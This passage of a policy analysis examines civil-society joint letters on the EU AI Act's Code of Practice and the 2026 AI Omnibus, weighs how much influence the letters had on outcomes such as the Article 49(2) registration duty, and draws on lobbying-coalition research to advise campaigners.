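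Another joint letter had less success. The second draft of the Code required providers to publish redacted versions of their safety frameworks and model reports, but the third required this only where publication was necessary to assess or reduce risk. According to its *Code of Practice* page, the European Writers' Council and several human and civil rights organisations used the letter to urge Virkkunen to restore public transparency. The final Code kept the "where necessary" condition and requires only summaries.

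The Code could not settle the question of staffing, but in a statement published with the safety chapter, its chairs and vice-chairs endorsed the figures of 100 and 200, which they attributed to "a group of AI experts". They also called on the Commission to set up regular reviews and a procedure for emergency updates. They had already recommended both in March, before the June letter.

Twenty-six companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, had signed the Code by the time its rules took effect. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Leading MEPs described the result as a compromise that kept the core protections.

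### The campaign against delay

By then a larger dispute had begun. On 3 July 2025, a week before the Code appeared, European chief executives asked von der Leyen for a "two-year clock-stop" on the Act. Their companies included ASML, Philips, Siemens and Mistral, according to Kroet (2025) in *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*. Caroli and Uuk (2025) counted 46 signatories and reported that the executives wanted to pause the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

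Civil-society coalitions answered six days later and wrote at least three more letters over the next nine months. The table compares each group's requests with the AI Omnibus as legislators adopted it in 2026.

| Date | Signatories | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 July 2025 | 46 chief executives | Two-year pause for high-risk and general-purpose rules | Partly met: shorter delay for high-risk rules only |
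| 9 July 2025 | 52 | No delay and no reopening of the Act | Refused |
| November 2025 | 127 | No reopening of the Act | Refused |
| 11 February 2026 | 60 | Keep registration for systems under the Article 6(3) exemption | Mostly met: registration stays, with less information |
| 15 April 2026 | 41 | Reject the whole Omnibus | Refused |

The July and November letters were sent while the Commission could still decide against a proposal, which it published on 19 November. The November letter had more than twice as many signatories as the July one. Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, the text of the April 2026 letter, refers to "over 133" earlier signatories and cites both campaigns. That is more than signed either letter but fewer than the sum of the two lists, so it may count those who signed both only once.

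The February letter was much narrower. It concerned the Commission's proposal to delete Article 49(2), the duty to register systems exempted under Article 6(3). According to EDRi's *AI Omnibus* (2026), the signatories warned that regulators would struggle to find risky systems if companies could exempt themselves without telling anyone. They also cited the Commission's own estimate that the deletion would save about €100 per company.

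This letter reached MEPs two days before their deadline for proposing amendments, and it also went to the member states, Virkkunen and Justice Commissioner Michael McGrath. The signatories included independent public authorities as well as campaign groups. EDRi still wanted legislators to reject the Omnibus entirely. In case they would not, it asked them to keep registration, protect the powers of national human rights bodies, refuse the delay, and stop larger companies from getting privileges meant for small ones.

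By April, Parliament and the Council had restored the registration duty in their versions but cut some of the information that providers must enter, including the countries where a system is on sale and the reason for exempting it. The reason matters more, because without it readers cannot judge from an entry whether the exemption is plausible. In the letter of 15 April, the coalition welcomed the duty's return and asked for the missing information as well.

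The main request in that letter had little chance of success, because trilogue was about to start and the coalition was asking all three institutions to abandon a law that each had already backed in some form. The coalition had good reason to complain about the procedure, because the Commission had presented the changes as technical and had not carried out an impact assessment. It also objected that human rights bodies would find it harder to get documents directly from companies and public authorities, and that Parliament's changes would weaken the rules for medical AI. Amnesty International's copy lists 40 organisations, one fewer than the usual 41.

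The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and policing from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the rules for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The executives got delays of sixteen and twelve months instead of the two years they had asked for, and the rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2025. The delay also meant that the rights coalition had to wait longer for the fundamental rights impact assessments it had campaigned for in 2023.

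The March 2025 signatories had wanted model providers to assess the risk of child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. On this one subject, the Omnibus went further than they had asked and banned AI that generates them.

### From the text to its enforcement

Other letters in 2026 were about whether the Commission was carrying out the Act as it stood. In April, ECNL coordinated the letter about the missing Advisory Forum. The Commission was by then already writing guidelines without the Forum's advice. The Commission later set the Forum up.

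AI safety groups worried mainly about whether the Commission had the staff and the will to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The Act allows it to fine providers of these models from 2 August 2026. Answering a question from the Polish MEP Piotr Müller in 2026, Virkkunen said the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). That was less than half of the 100 that the June 2025 signatories had wanted for the unit. On 31 July, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the Commission was creating a team of 38. Even if all 38 were additional safety staff, the total would probably still be below 100.

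By that month, researchers and civil-society representatives had also written to von der Leyen and Virkkunen, asking the Commission to make full use of its enforcement powers over models with systemic risk. According to CERNAI, a research centre whose director signed the letter, the other signatories included Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and several MEPs. Bengio had chaired one of the working groups that drafted the Code.

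## Do such letters change outcomes, and how should a coalition use them?

The AI Omnibus kept the registration duty that sixty signatories had defended in February 2026. Political scientists call such a result preference attainment, meaning that the final text is close to what a group asked for, whatever the cause. Influence is the part of the outcome that would not have happened without the group's action. Measuring influence would require knowing what legislators would have done if nobody had written to them.

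### Why a good result proves little

Coalitions often write to people who already agree with them. The July 2023 statement defended several measures that Parliament had already adopted, so the coalition could get what it wanted on those measures without changing anyone's mind.

Others may also be asking for the same thing. In March 2025, eight of the Act's negotiators and a coalition of civil-society groups made the same complaint to Commissioner Virkkunen within days of each other. Even if outside pressure produced the firmer wording in the final Code of Practice, nobody can tell how much of the change was due to the coalition and how much to the negotiators.

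Letters also go out alongside meetings and draft amendments. If an MEP tabled wording from the amendments linked in the April 2023 letter, the cause could have been the letter, the amendments or a conversation weeks earlier.

Failures are just as hard to interpret. The rights coalition did not win most of its demands on police AI, but the negotiators might have dropped Parliament's bans altogether if they had faced less pressure.

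### The registration duty, step by step

The February 2026 letter is a useful test because the signatories made one request and the institutions' drafts are dated. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed deleting the duty to register systems exempted under Article 6(3).

Governments were questioning the deletion within a month. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025) contains the Commission's answers at a meeting on 15 December. Asked how authorities could monitor the exemption and prevent abuse, the Commission replied that providers would still have to document their reasons, that authorities could override a wrongful exemption and fine the provider, and that anyone could complain.

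The subject came up again on 9 January, in a second set of answers (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII*, 2026). Asked whether it had considered ways to cut paperwork while keeping exempted systems traceable, the Commission called the deletion "proportionate and balanced".

The EDPB, the board of national data protection authorities, and the EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, objected next. They warned that the change would encourage providers to claim exemptions they did not deserve (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). They adopted this opinion on 20 January (Pingen, 2026, *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards*).

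Three days later, the Council presidency, then held by Cyprus, circulated an explanatory note on its first compromise text. The note, also titled *Omnibus VII* (2026), proposed restoring the duty and removing two items from the registration form. EDRi announced the coalition's letter on 11 February, 19 days after the date on the note. The signatories do not mention the Council's draft. The copy in Access Now's *A call to EU legislators* is undated, so they may have sent the letter a little before EDRi announced it.

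The letter is therefore probably not why the presidency restored the duty. The presidency based its text on feedback from member states, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council puts brakes on Commission's ambitions to simplify AI Act*. Campaigners may have shaped that feedback through earlier meetings or the November letter from 127 organisations, but that influence would not have come from this letter.

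Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Covington, links the restoration to the data protection authorities' concerns. That link is plausible but unproven. In its note, the presidency attributes two other changes to the authorities' opinion, but not this one, and three days is a short time to redraft a text.

An effect is more likely in Parliament. Agence Europe's *Revision of AI Act* says the first draft of Parliament's report made only minor amendments to the Commission's proposal. MEPs had until 13 February to table more, and on 18 March the two lead committees voted to restore the duty. If the draft report accepted the deletion and MEPs then tabled amendments using the signatories' arguments, that would be real evidence of an effect. But MEPs could have taken the idea from the Council, because the press had reported the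 presidency's text on 26 January (Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU countries edge toward fixed AI Act legal deadlines*).

The effect appears to have been small. Parliament and the Council also restored a stricter test for using sensitive personal data to detect bias, Inside Privacy reports, although the February signatories had not asked for this. Legislators were evidently willing to reject parts of the proposal that had no joint letter devoted to them.

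The second comparison is with the letter of 15 April, published by Amnesty International, in which the coalition asked for the dropped registration details to be restored. Neither institution had agreed to restore them, and the final law kept the simplified form, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The registration duty would probably have survived without the February letter.

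Better evidence could still emerge, such as an amendment copied from the letter, an official's account of what changed their mind, or minutes in which a government changes its position after receiving the letter. Investigate Europe's journalists obtained minutes of this kind for the 2023 negotiations.

### What the campaigners and their funder claim

Campaigners have claimed more influence for their earlier work. In its review of the Commission's 2021 proposal, EDRi pointed out that the proposal contained bans, whereas the Commission's earlier White Paper had relied on a risk-based approach alone. EDRi also found its own language in the proposal. Shared wording is weak evidence of influence when the phrase is as ordinary as "persons or groups". It is somewhat stronger evidence for "perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination", though the Commission and EDRi could have taken those words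 from the same source.

The remarks EDRi attributes to Commission staff are stronger evidence, because they concern what would have happened without civil-society campaigning. A number of staff said, publicly and privately, that the proposal would not have included Article 5, the list of bans, without it. A member of Commissioner Vestager's cabinet said of the NGOs' impact, "I would not have imagined this a year ago".

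These people were well placed to know, but EDRi does not name them, and officials have reasons to be polite to campaigners they will meet again. They were also crediting a whole campaign, including a citizens' initiative with its own publicity, rather than the letters in particular.

The 116 MEPs who wrote in support of EDRi's open letter provide more direct evidence about letters. Their response shows that a letter can give sympathetic politicians something to endorse, which makes the demand harder for the Commission to ignore. It does not show that any of them changed their minds. EDRi describes the 283 MEPs who backed its campaign in a key vote as "almost half" of Parliament, but Parliament had 705 seats, so the share was about 40%.

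The European AI & Society Fund's *Impact report* (2023) draws on reports from sixteen grantees and credits their collaboration with "tangible victories" in Parliament's position on the AI Act, including the bans on biometric identification and predictive policing. EDRi told the fund that without the coalition "there wouldn't be any of the achievements".

The fund described preference attainment when the coalition was doing best. The grantees wrote their reports in April 2023, and the fund added the result of Parliament's vote before publishing in October. By December, negotiators had weakened most of these measures. Grantees also have a reason to impress their funder, and the fund used the results to argue that more money would achieve more. In a later report for the same funder, Iwańska and colleagues were less enthusiastic. They wrote that campaigners had secured "some significant improvements"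 but that many were disappointed with the final text.

The most convincing claim in the fund's report concerns the work of one organisation, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), rather than a joint letter. ICCL found technical errors that could have led to standards with the wrong performance measures for AI systems, and the Commission dealt with them when it asked the European standards bodies to draft the standards. According to the fund, no other organisation had identified these errors, so ICCL does not share the credit with allies. It had used its grant to hire a technology specialist who could give legislators expertise that they otherwise found mainly in industry.

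### What research on lobbying coalitions has found

*When Diversity Works*, by the political scientist Wiebke Marie Junk, examines whether a coalition does better when its members represent different kinds of interest, such as NGOs and business associations. It compares 122 coalitions on 50 political issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

More diverse coalitions were significantly more successful on issues that many groups were lobbying on, but less successful on issues with little lobbying. Junk's explanation is that policymakers worry more about a lack of broad support when many groups are watching. Heavy lobbying also gives dissimilar partners more reason to overcome their differences. When there is little lobbying, partners still have to settle their disagreements, but showing broad support helps them less.

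More signatures do not necessarily produce better results. The July 2023 statement had about 150 signatories, but nearly all were civil-society groups. The February 2026 letter had only 60 (52 organisations and eight individuals), but they included trade unions, an investors' alliance and Norway's equality ombud. No industry association signed it.

Junk also measured success by how closely outcomes matched a coalition's preferences, which makes influence hard to prove. Diverse coalitions might form around proposals that were already likely to pass.

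A second study by Junk, also of 50 issues in the same five countries, looked at individual advocates who shared information, coordinated strategy or ran campaigns together. Those who cooperated more had more influence, though the gain was greatest for advocates with little money to spend on the issue and faded for the richest. Spending more had no reliable effect overall. But the study measured perceived influence, and those perceptions can be wrong.

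Other researchers have found the opposite. In *Lobbying coalitions and their determinants*, Pritoni, Bitonti and Montalbano reviewed 80 articles published between 1985 and 2023, 41 of them on the United States and 25 on the EU. They called the results on whether coalitions increase lobbying success "contradictory", citing two studies that found a positive relationship and four that found a negative one.

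The kinds of groups that form coalitions may explain some of this disagreement. Marcel Hanegraaff and Andrea Pritoni compared weak groups to wolves, which hunt in packs because they lack the strength of lions. In the review, 11 of 12 tests supported the idea that weaker groups are more likely to join coalitions. But five of seven tests supported the idea that stronger groups are more likely to join, perhaps because a group needs some staff and money to take part at all. Groups also tend to form coalitions on prominent, heavily contested issues. If coalitions consist mostly of weaker groups in difficult fights, they will often lose even when cooperation helps them.

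These findings apply better to the drafting group than to everyone who signs. Pritoni and colleagues found that 59 of the 80 articles defined a coalition by coordinated activity, which fits organisations such as EDRi and Access Now that plan a campaign together for years. An organisation that only adds its name has shown that it shares a goal but has not pooled information or staff. Junk's studies also cover national politics, where lobbyists deal with a single government instead of three EU institutions.

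### Planning a letter

Research helps mainly with choosing partners for a letter. The advice below on timing and addressees is based on the dates and procedures in these cases, and most of the rest is based on campaigners' experience.

A letter should arrive while officials are still forming a view. In the registration case, the best time to write to governments was December, when their officials were questioning the Commission. The presidency's note was ready about nine weeks after the proposal. The coalition could have written much of its February letter in November, when the Commission published the deletion.

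Meeting officials before drafting also helps, because the other side's main arguments may not be public. The February signatories attacked the Commission's argument about costs, but in the Council meetings the Commission also argued that other safeguards would remain and that exempt providers would no longer risk penalties for failing to register.

The signatories did not answer either argument directly, although they could reasonably have replied to the first that an authority is unlikely to ask for documents about a system it has never heard of. The Council papers were restricted, so the drafting group may not have seen them, but a friendly official could have explained what governments were worried about.

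The same letter went to MEPs, governments and two commissioners, who had different powers. A short covering note could have asked MEPs to table an amendment and governments to support the presidency's text.

National governments deserve more of the effort than they usually get, since they were responsible for much of what the coalition lost on police AI in 2023. The European AI & Society Fund's grantees found the Council opaque and closed to civil society. National members should therefore approach their own ministries, because a network's Brussels office has little influence over a national government.

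The February signatories asked legislators to reject paragraphs 6, 14 and 32 of the proposal, a request an MEP could act on without drafting anything. Requests to abandon the whole Omnibus failed, and they gave sympathetic legislators much less to act on. This comparison overstates the advantage of a narrow request, because the Council presidency already agreed with the February letter, but a precise request is still easier to grant.

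Specific policy requests take preparation, and grantees of the European AI Fund reported that they struggled to formulate them and to find the best moment to intervene. A broad statement is more useful at the start of a campaign, when groups need a common position on which to base later demands. Examples help both then and later. EDRi learned that policymakers valued specific case studies from NGOs with local or national contacts.

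Junk's results suggest that a coalition should recruit partners with visibly different interests when an issue attracts a lot of lobbying, and stay small and expert when it does not. In February, the signatories argued that the deletion would let careless companies undercut responsible ones, an argument a business association could have made more credibly.

Unusual partners can also improve the content by contributing knowledge as well as their names. When technology companies promoted emotion recognition as useful to autistic people, Access Now and EDRi contacted the European Disability Forum and the European Council of Autistic People, which doubted that the technology was needed or would work. The coalition added input from the autistic people's council to its position on the Act. This example comes from a single campaign.

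Most of the European AI & Society Fund's grantees considered coalitions effective, but they said that building them took time, money and commitment. Unplanned work to answer industry lobbying also used up resources. A narrow joint text takes fewer resources to agree on if members pursue their other demands separately. AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, signed the February letter, which covered only registration. In its own position paper, *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), it also opposed the delay to the Act and the wider use of sensitive data.

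An organisation should decline to sign a letter that asks for less than the organisation could get alone, or whose other signatories would damage its standing with the people it represents. Junk lists reputational risk among the costs of working with dissimilar partners. A narrow text reduces that risk. In March 2025, for example, rights groups and AI safety groups signed the same letter on the Code of Practice without endorsing each other's wider aims. ICCL's experience suggests that a specialist organisation that has found a technical error should usually write to the responsible officials on its own.

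An organisation's wealth matters less in deciding whether to sign a finished letter. Junk found that richer advocates gained little from active cooperation, but signing takes almost no resources.

Before sending a letter, the drafting group should record each institution's position on each demand. Afterwards it can compare the next drafts with this record, ask officials what persuaded them and request the relevant documents. This takes a few days at most and would give the next coalition better evidence than campaigners have now.

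The group should also check the next draft for requirements that have been weakened but not removed. The press had reported by 26 January that the Council's text would simplify registration, but the February letter does not mention the information that providers would no longer have to enter. The coalition asked for this information to be restored on 15 April, after the Council had adopted its position and Parliament's committees had voted on theirs.
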